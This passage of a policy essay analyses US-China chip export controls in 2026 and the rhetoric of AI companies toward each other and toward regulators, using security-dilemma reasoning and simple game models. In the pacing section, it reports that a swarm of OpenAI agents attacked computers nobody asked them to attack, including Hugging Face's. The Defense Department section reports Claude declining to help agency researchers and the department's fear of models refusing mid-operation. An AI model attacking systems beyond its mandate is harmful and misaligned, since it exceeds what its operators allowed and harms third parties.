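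On Tuesday both ministries condemned the new rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Investors expected Chinese AI companies to suffer and Chinese chipmakers to benefit. The Business Times reports that shares in the AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%.

On Wednesday Xi met Trump at the airport, and the two men briefly hugged beside the aircraft. Xi had not greeted any foreign leader this way since he took power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). But he was returning a courtesy, because Trump had received him the same way in September.

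The rule took effect on Thursday, the day the leaders held their talks. The Chinese account of the meeting was friendly. Xi said that disagreements the two sides could not resolve at once "should be constructively managed", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). The published passages cover trade, drugs, fraud, AI safety and Taiwan, but not chips. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an outside expert mentions the rule, but Xi does not in the remarks quoted. A summary by the Romanian news site HotNews.ro, *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, also mentions no complaint about chips. A Bloomberg article carried by NDTV interpreted the line about managing disagreements as a veiled reference to the rule.

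The omission matters because Xi had complained to an American president about export controls before. In November 2023, according to China's account, he told Joe Biden near San Francisco that the controls seriously harmed China's legitimate interests and that stifling its technology deprived the Chinese people of their right to development. Controls were tighter in 2026, but the public account of what he said that year was much milder.

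### What followed into December

On Monday 23 November, a reporter asked Guo about American chip sales. According to Global Times, he said only that China had already made its position clear. The same day, Trump helped Jensen Huang, who had been the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, return as head of Nvidia. Huang had left earlier that month over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China.

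On Tuesday the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. A researcher at an institute attached to the ministry called the extension a sign of goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, was more skeptical. She said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension was only for two months and that China still banned exports to the American military. The wider truce expires on 10 January, so Beijing kept the threat available for the next negotiation.

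The mood then worsened in late November. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, in line with an earlier agreement. In reply, the Chinese commerce ministry asked for talks and reserved the right to respond. On 30 November China announced export licences for some advanced robots. Within hours, three American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China.

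China's robot export controls weren't clearly a response to the chip rule. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*, a Bloomberg report, calls them retaliation for American restrictions on foreign robots in July. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* quotes an expert who thought China wanted to keep military technology from foreign armies. The reports also disagree about which robots the controls cover. Bloomberg's headline is about humanoids, while AP finds that the rules largely exempt finished two-legged robots and apply mainly to heavier, faster or more agile machines, such as robot dogs.

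On 1 December the commerce ministry included the remote-access rule in a long list of complaints. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*, the ministry's spokesman says that China's new laws are defensive, that law-abiding companies have nothing to fear, and that only "those who abuse unilateral sanctions" feel nervous about them. Acheson made the same argument about NATO in 1949.

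Three days later, after Huang told Congress he believed smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, Guo condemned the creation of a "technological iron curtain". Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* adds that the new restrictions had reportedly slowed some Chinese AI models.

### Formula, threats and the difference between ministries and leaders

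Most of Guo's remarks on 17 November repeated standard Chinese complaints. Xinhua reports nine complaints or warnings, including that Washington was overstretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls, harming Chinese companies and damaging supply chains. Eight of them closely match statements the two ministries made in January 2025. The commerce ministry used several again in June 2026, when Washington closed a smaller loophole, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). The ninth, that Washington had broken an understanding between the two sides, was new in November, as China had no such understanding with the outgoing Biden administration.

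The warnings varied more than the accusations. In June the ministry said that China "has always opposed" such practices and urged Washington to correct them, but Xinhua's report included no threat. In November, Global Times reported that the ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" and had promised countermeasures to protect China's sovereignty and security. The threat, which usually comes in the last sentence of a statement, is probably a better guide than the accusations to how seriously Beijing takes a measure. It is still a weak guide, because after more than two weeks the ministry had not carried out November's threat.

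Judging by their timing, the chip controls clearly triggered many of the statements and at least one act of retaliation, the minerals ban of December 2024. Official statements usually came within a day, while retaliation took between a day and several months. This suggests that the leadership weighed each case separately and the spokesmen followed a routine.

The test of proportion gives a puzzling result, because Guo's language was harsher about the AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington never enforced, than about the remote-access rule, which took effect within three days. Bargaining explains this better than fear or anger. In January 2025 Beijing had nothing to gain from politeness to a government with a week left in office, while in November 2026 it had a summit to protect. Guo may also have been milder about the remote-access rule because its harm was delayed. Jones Day's *United States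 Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that existing data centres have 90 days to obtain licences. The deadline is 17 February, more than five weeks after the truce expires, so Beijing may still retaliate when Chinese companies begin to lose their rented computers.

Easing US pressure has changed China's actions more than its rhetoric. After the Busan meeting, China suspended its broadest rare-earth controls and Xi's public tone warmed, but his ministries kept complaining. They had some reason to, since the commerce ministry counted more than 20 hostile measures by the US Federal Communications Commission after the meeting, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Because each side keeps testing the truce, we can't tell from it what Beijing would say if the pressure stopped.

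Beijing showed little gratitude when the United States eased its chip controls. Washington has allowed China to buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, under licence. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the product line to China. Beijing may be discouraging orders because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips whatever Washington does, or because it fears that a seller who has cut China off before will do so again.

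Records of what officials said in private are closed, and comparing what ministries and leaders say in public only partly makes up for this. Spokesmen seem to put the grievance on record while Xi protects his relationship with Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that "Trump is Xi's best option" because Chinese officials could see that the administration was divided. They had good evidence for this, since the Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its rule, and Trump's help for Huang a week later conflicted with it. In Global Times, the scholar Chen Hong attributed the rule to domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles", an explanation that would give Beijing a reason to stay polite to Trump.

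Xi's warmth is weak evidence about his long-term aims, because a hug at an airport commits him to nothing and a two-month extension is easy to reverse. China would want to keep the truce while it built its own chips whether it was frightened or ambitious. But his restraint is evidence against the simplest version of the spiral model, in which each round of pressure brings a harsher reply.

### Whether self-reliance came before the controls

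Supporters of the controls say that Beijing was going to replace American chips anyway, because its policy of doing so came before the controls. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that China set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, while broad American controls began to take shape only after 2019. It also quotes *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan issued in 2015, which called for breakthroughs in chips related to national information security.

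The Chinese documents mostly support this, and some are older than the ones FDD chose. A 2006 science plan aimed to cut China's dependence on foreign technology to 30% or less by 2020 and made advanced chips one of its major projects. In April 2016 Xi said other countries' control of core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. That was two years before Washington nearly bankrupted the Chinese telecoms company ZTE by cutting off its supply of American parts.

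One of FDD's quotations doesn't support the argument, however, because it comes from the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, which China adopted in March 2021, after the United States had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips. The passage FDD quotes from the previous plan, for 2016 to 2020, lists integrated circuits among promising industries, along with wearable devices. The passage from the later plan names design tools, key equipment and high-purity materials, the sort of inputs a foreign government could withhold. Two short extracts can't prove a change of policy, but they suggest that China's aim was shifting from developing an industry to surviving an embargo.

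China's chip funding also rose after the October 2022 controls. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, so the third round was about as large as the first two together. But chipmaking had also become more expensive, so the controls don't explain all of the increase.

The larger effect was probably on private companies. Before the controls, a Chinese company could endorse self-reliance and still buy Nvidia's better products. Afterwards, it could lose access to them at any time, so it had a commercial reason to become self-reliant, as the government wanted. Gulf News reports that Alibaba was using its own chips to train its next model and that DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that Beijing wanted to wean itself off the United States within two to three years,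 and that its timeline has "accelerated but hasn't changed".

FDD answers that the controls still slow China down, because substitutes are worse and China can't yet make some of the machinery. It also says that repeal would speed up self-reliance, because Chinese companies would stockpile American parts and copy them. Both sides may be right, since the controls could well make companies try harder while making success more difficult.

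But the policy's age doesn't show that China's hostility is intrinsic. Jervis expects even states that seek only security to reduce their dependence on a rival. The early documents are evidence that Beijing felt vulnerable before 2019. They may also reflect earlier American pressure, since the United States had restricted exports with military uses for decades and in 2015 stopped Intel from supplying its fastest processors to Chinese supercomputing centres.

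### Whether the AI race is an American story

Rendall and colleagues write that a narrative of an ongoing race with China has taken hold in the United States. They cite a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, and give examples including a congressional commission's recommendation of a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI and Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that American policy intended to win a race could provoke China into joining one.

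Public language certainly differs. Chinese officials call AI a shared asset of humanity, and Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen for cooperation to keep it under human control. But a country in second place would say this whether or not it was racing. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, but it was mainly about industry and the economy, so it is better evidence of ambition than of a race to build superintelligence.

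The chip controls make it hard to tell whether China doesn't want to race or can't get enough chips to do so. ChinaTalk cites a forecast that Chinese companies would lease nearly 4 gigawatts of data centres abroad by 2029, against 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity expected in the United States by the end of 2026. A gap like this would be expected if China weren't racing, but the controls could also explain it. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and Washington returned the applications without a decision. The companies may have wanted the chips simply to serve customers, though.

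The claim that the narrative could create a race is easier to defend. If American leaders promise to win, Beijing has less reason to expect restraint, and in the assurance game a small loss of trust can lead a state that seeks security to race. By Kot's reasoning, a Manhattan Project would also make American AI companies look more like part of the military.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI altogether. The danger of losing control has a surprising effect on the game. Suppose that being exploited brings an extra loss L, and that any race, even by one side, exposes both to a loss c because AI might escape human control. Restraint is then worth 3p − (L + c)(1 − p), and racing is worth 1 + p − c. Restraint is better when

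p > (1 + L) / (2 + L + c).

With neither danger, the threshold is the familiar 0.5. It rises to 0.95 if L is 18 and c is zero, but falls to 0.475 if both governments also believe that c is 20, because racing no longer offers much protection. So restraint becomes almost impossible if governments believe the winner takes everything, and easier again if they believe both sides may lose. The second belief helps only if both governments hold it and neither expects to control a superintelligence better than the other would. American and Chinese AI companies make versions of both claims for their own reasons.

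Some evidence suggests that rivalry doesn't rule out cooperation. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed three days after the chip rule that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that officials also planned a first dialogue on AI safety. The controls didn't prevent these agreements, but such agreements require little of either side, and it is hard to see how either could check the promise about military decisions.

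### The case for controls despite provocation

The best argument for the controls holds whether Beijing is motivated by greed or fear. A greedy China would take longer to build dangerous AI weapons with fewer advanced chips, and a frightened one would mostly respond with words, as it did in November 2026. FDD adds that controls can work even if some chips get through. Smugglers deliver small, irregular batches at high prices, which makes it hard to train a large model on smuggled chips.

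ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the remote-access rule stops, China's frontier computing will be slightly more than a month further behind at the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat less than 60%. Whether it stops that much depends on enforcement, which Trump's support for Huang has put in doubt, and on how officials treat companies that say they are only recommending videos. The estimate also covers computing power but not AI ability. Chinese developers can narrow the gap in ability by copying or stealing American work, and the rule gives them more reason to try.

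Beijing could do more than hold a few angry briefings. Its response to pressure in 2025 threatened factories across the world and helped to force an American retreat. The rule could also gradually speed up China's own chipmaking. If it delays China by six months but the urgency it creates brings good Chinese chips forward by four, the net gain is only two months, and Washington will have given up some influence over a customer. No one knows the real size of either effect.

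This argument has the same flaw as Crowe's advice about Germany. The controls would harm even a well-meaning China, whose companies and patients could use the chips too. That harm may still be acceptable if the military danger is great enough. A supporter who expects AI to decide a war over Taiwan will want to be almost certain that China means well before relaxing any controls.

Washington could reduce the provocation without giving up the controls. ChinaTalk notes that officials will judge data-centre licence applications case by case, and that the rule doesn't specify their criteria. Chinese companies therefore can't know what would satisfy the officials, and Beijing can't tell whether any application could succeed. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the rule until 18 January 2027. It could specify in the final version what evidence of civilian use will earn a licence, and then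 grant licences to the companies that provide it.

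## Hostile rhetoric among AI companies and their regulators

AI companies also try to hold each other back by cancelling contracts, barring customers or asking governments to restrict a competitor. Governments restrict the companies too, and the statements that follow can sound much like those of a foreign ministry. Researchers have counted KCNA's threats over many years, but nobody seems to have done this for AI companies. The evidence here consists of individual cases, which can illustrate how pressure leads to hostile words but can't show how often it does.

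### Where companies resemble rival states

Outsiders find a company's motives as hard to judge as a state's. A company that calls for caution may be worried about its technology, or it may want its competitors to slow down. Companies also fear falling behind. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In the assurance game, a company in that position will race if it doubts that its rivals will hold back.

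The comparison fails in other ways. Herz traced the security dilemma to the lack of a common authority, and companies have one. A company that thinks a restriction is unlawful can sue, whereas a government in the same position usually has to retaliate or put up with it. Contracts set out in advance what each side may do and how much notice it must give. A company that seems vindictive or unreliable may also lose customers.

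A common authority can also make restraint harder. Two states that want to end an arms race can do so without anyone's permission, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that some forms of coordination between companies to slow AI development are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

A company would oppose an expensive rule whether or not it felt threatened, so its opposition is weak evidence that it feels threatened. Its support can be just as hard to interpret, since a rule may hurt its smaller competitors more.

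### California's SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state's attorney general sue developers over serious harm.

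OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks because they affected national security. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. Kwon's letter didn't strictly contradict Altman's testimony, since both men favoured federal rules, but favouring them was easy because Congress was unlikely to pass them.

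Anthropic had said in July that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. They made many of the changes on 15 August, and six days later Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. This is a rare relief test with a clear date. Anthropic's objections shrank when the pressure did, which suggests that the original provisions had caused them. The same changes didn't satisfy OpenAI, whose letter came after them. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to obey the law, endorsed the bill on 26 August. The companies responded very differently to the same bill, so the pressure alone can't explain what they said.

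Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. OpenAI was still complaining about state AI laws the following March, but the pressure had not really ended, because other states were drafting their own bills. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic, by contrast, backed later transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then called for mandatory testing and an agency that could block dangerous models.

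Anthropic might gain from such laws if they burden its smaller competitors. Lawfare reports that two of the laws apply certain provisions only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, but that startups dispute whether this spares them. Ojha makes a better argument for Anthropic's sincerity in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, pointing out that Amodei asked for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept asking once Anthropic had taken the lead. But Anthropic has always presented itself as the careful company, so consistently asking for regulation also suits its brand.

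### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in 2026 was far more bitter. Anthropic let the department use its Claude models for classified work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 26 February Amodei said that he could not "in good conscience" agree, but stressed how much he wanted to help defend the country. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". On 3 March Hegseth formally barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

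The administration, the stronger side, used the harsher public language. Anthropic had good reasons to sound moderate, since it was about to ask judges for help and most of its customers were businesses. Amodei was less restrained in private. In a message to employees that leaked in early March, he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because he had not given Trump "dictator-style praise", and he soon apologised for the tone. This one message suggests that the company's public calm hid anger, although Amodei was still writing to staff he wanted to keep.

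Two courts then examined the same facts and disagreed about what had caused the restriction. On 27 August a federal court in California found that the department had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order and that its public advocacy was unrelated. If the California court was right, Anthropic's criticism provoked the containment, whereas the containment usually comes first.

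The two laws also treat Anthropic's motives differently. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, and the court found no bad motive. The law in the Washington case covers "any person", so the appeals court did not have to find hostile intent. Steptoe explains that the appeals court relied on two incidents. Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that an operation the department was considering would break Claude's terms of use. The department feared that soldiers might die if an AI model refused to cooperate during an operation.

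The court's reasoning resembles Crowe's about Germany and has the same disadvantage. A supplier that only wants to keep two limits in its contract can be excluded like a saboteur, even if it proves that it means well.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that Anthropic challenged the September ruling and that the designation was still in force in mid-November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) applauds the White House for setting up an AI incident hotline with China. His public tone had softened even though the department had not withdrawn the designation. By then he was asking for federal legislation, so he had a strong reason to be polite.

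In June 2026, the administration pressed OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to customers that officials had vetted. OpenAI was polite from the start and complied, but RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default". It expected wider access in return, and it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could make other contractors more careful about publicising their disputes with the department. Pressure from a powerful customer may therefore make companies quieter without making them less resentful.

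Companies, like states, have reason to stay wary after a restriction ends if they expect it to return. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the government's changing treatment of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, as unpredictable.

### When companies cut each other off

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by firms from countries where it doesn't offer its products, especially China. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the government. Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.AI, responded commercially, with a special offer for Claude users who switched to its model. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, was more critical. He wrote that Anthropic's anti-Chinese statements accounted for about 40% of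 his decision to leave.

American companies have also accused Chinese developers of distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Robo Rhythms blog post *Anthropic Says 2028 Decides the US-China AI Race* reports that Anthropic later described such copying as industrial espionage.

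The bans probably contributed to the accusations. A Chinese company that can't buy access has to disguise itself to get it, and the disguise looks like proof of bad intentions. But lifting the bans would not have ended the dispute, because the American companies forbid all customers to train competing models this way. Even a developer that no one is trying to contain has a commercial reason to copy a better model.

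The dispute over Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, involved only American companies. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted to compete with coding tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final date.

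OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI "cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service". It accuses Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and says that Musk admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. In this case, OpenAI was the side imposing the restriction, and it used hostile rhetoric to justify its decision to the developers who would lose access. States also justify restrictions this way, but they can rarely quote a rival's sworn testimony.

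OpenAI might have withdrawn from Cursor out of distrust or to weaken a competitor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a way to compete and strengthened OpenAI's own coding tool. It also reports that developers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, and OpenAI says it gave the longest notice the contract allowed. A company that only wanted to damage Cursor would probably have been less generous, but OpenAI also refused to supply any future models.

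The contract made restraint difficult. OpenAI could cancel only for a limited time after Cursor changed hands, so it had to decide whether to cancel before seeing how SpaceX behaved. States face similar pressure to act early in a crisis when offence has the advantage.

### The race narrative in submissions to Washington

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the replies as evidence that AI companies had adopted the narrative of a race with China. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. Anthropic wrote of China's efforts to build AI with both civilian and military uses, and Amazon linked national security to open markets.

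Each company tied its own requests to this threat. OpenAI argued that state AI laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked for more energy and for federal agencies that could assess powerful AI systems quickly. Abiri concludes that the narrative persists because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

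The submissions are weaker evidence than they look. Trump had already ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so companies that wrote about dominance were repeating his words and might have written differently to another government. Abiri also quotes Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. That was years before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone in Washington was talking about a race to superintelligence. The argument can therefore be useful against regulation even without a fear of losing such a race.

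Companies may still be frightened, and one way to check is to look at what they give up. Anthropic has said that excluding Chinese-controlled customers cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which makes its concern about China more believable. Its support for chip controls is less convincing, because the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. OpenAI presented a data-centre deal with the United Arab Emirates, a hereditary autocracy, as a win for democracy. Helen Toner told 80,000 Hours that this "certainly looks cynical", though she is not neutral, since she was on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in 2023.

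Companies can also draw opposite conclusions from the race. OpenAI cited it in 2025 as a reason to avoid state rules. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States needs a larger lead, because a close race makes companies rush their safety tests and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Lobbying seems to explain each company's requests better than fear does. The fear may still be sincere, because people often come to believe arguments that benefit them.

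Chinese officials who read that American companies must defeat the Communist Party may react the same way whether or not the companies believe it, since the officials have little reason to care which sentences a lobbyist wrote. Abiri finds that the race was used similarly in Beijing, where regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI in 2023, though he has to infer their reasons from public statements and successive drafts.

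### The pacing commitments of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own.

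Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The exchange resembles the first step of Osgood's programme. By late November evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and Amodei announced that the company had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. After training each model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models.

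*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, helps to show how costly these signals were. It adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's tied hands and sunk costs: instalment costs, which the sender pays later, and reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can partly recover. Anthropic's measures fit these four kinds roughly as follows.

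| Measure | Kind of cost | What Anthropic gives up | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Tied hands at the announcement, then instalments | Secrecy, and control over bad news | The evaluators, and the public if they can publish freely |
| **Six-week delay** | Sunk | Part of a lead that may last only a few months | Mainly Anthropic |
| **14-day waiting period** | Instalments | Two weeks of faster research after each advance | Possibly the evaluators |
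| **Moving more than 100 staff to safety work** | Reducible | Faster progress now, perhaps in return for a more reliable product | Mainly Anthropic |

The outside evaluators are probably the best signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it implies. A company can announce a waiting period and quietly ignore it, but this is harder when outsiders work alongside its staff. If a typical lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up about half of it, which would be a serious sacrifice. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its investor prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk under securities law,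 which has no equivalent for governments' promises to rivals.

Anthropic also had something to gain from these signals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his appeal. A leader benefits if everyone slows down, and investors may like a company that looks responsible. Suppose that 70% of companies that sincerely want a slower pace would admit evaluators, as would 50% of those that mainly want a good reputation. An observer who started with a 0.5 probability that Anthropic is sincere would raise it to only 0.58 on this evidence. Suppose the evaluators then publish something embarrassing, and 80% of the sincere companies but only 30% of the others would let them stay. If Anthropic lets them stay, the estimate rises to 0.79, so under these assumptions keeping the commitment after embarrassment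 is stronger evidence of sincerity than admitting evaluators in the first place.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while it tries to improve the industry's standards, and that competitors will copy both. If so, even a sincere signal of caution might do little to slow the race.

The other companies gave up less. Altman's pledge to admit evaluators was a real concession, but he might have made it without Amodei's example. He said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and more than 300 of its employees had signed a public statement on the subject by late July. Altman also said that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's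 Call*, OpenAI's finance chief had recently told staff that a sale could come as early as 2027, so Altman gave up little by ruling out 2026.

Musk made no commitments. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Still, his change of tone was remarkable, because in February he had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". But by September Anthropic was renting a great deal of computing power from him, which probably explains his warmth at least as well as the evaluators do.

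### Whether hostility fell afterwards

The three executives were clearly more civil to one another in September than they had been earlier in the year. Amodei made this easier by writing that it would be a mistake to treat the attack on Hugging Face as one company's failure, and by mentioning similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. Without such acknowledgments, a signal of restraint can sound like an accusation. A 2023 CSET report praised Anthropic for holding back Claude and contrasted this with the rush that followed ChatGPT. Altman complained to Toner, who co-wrote the report, that it could harm OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company.

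The civility may not have extended to relations between Altman and Musk. Each had agreed with Amodei, which required no concession to the other, and OpenAI had accused Musk's companies of breaking contracts only two weeks before. Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic look better. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). By then the two companies were proposing different ways to slow AI development, which is a milder kind of competition than trading accusations.

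Governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the appeals court ruled against Anthropic less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb the country's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei had invited Beijing to coordinate on safety, but he also wanted Washington to keep its export controls. Companies that already had the chips could find his appeal reassuring, while a Chinese reader could reasonably see it as another restriction.
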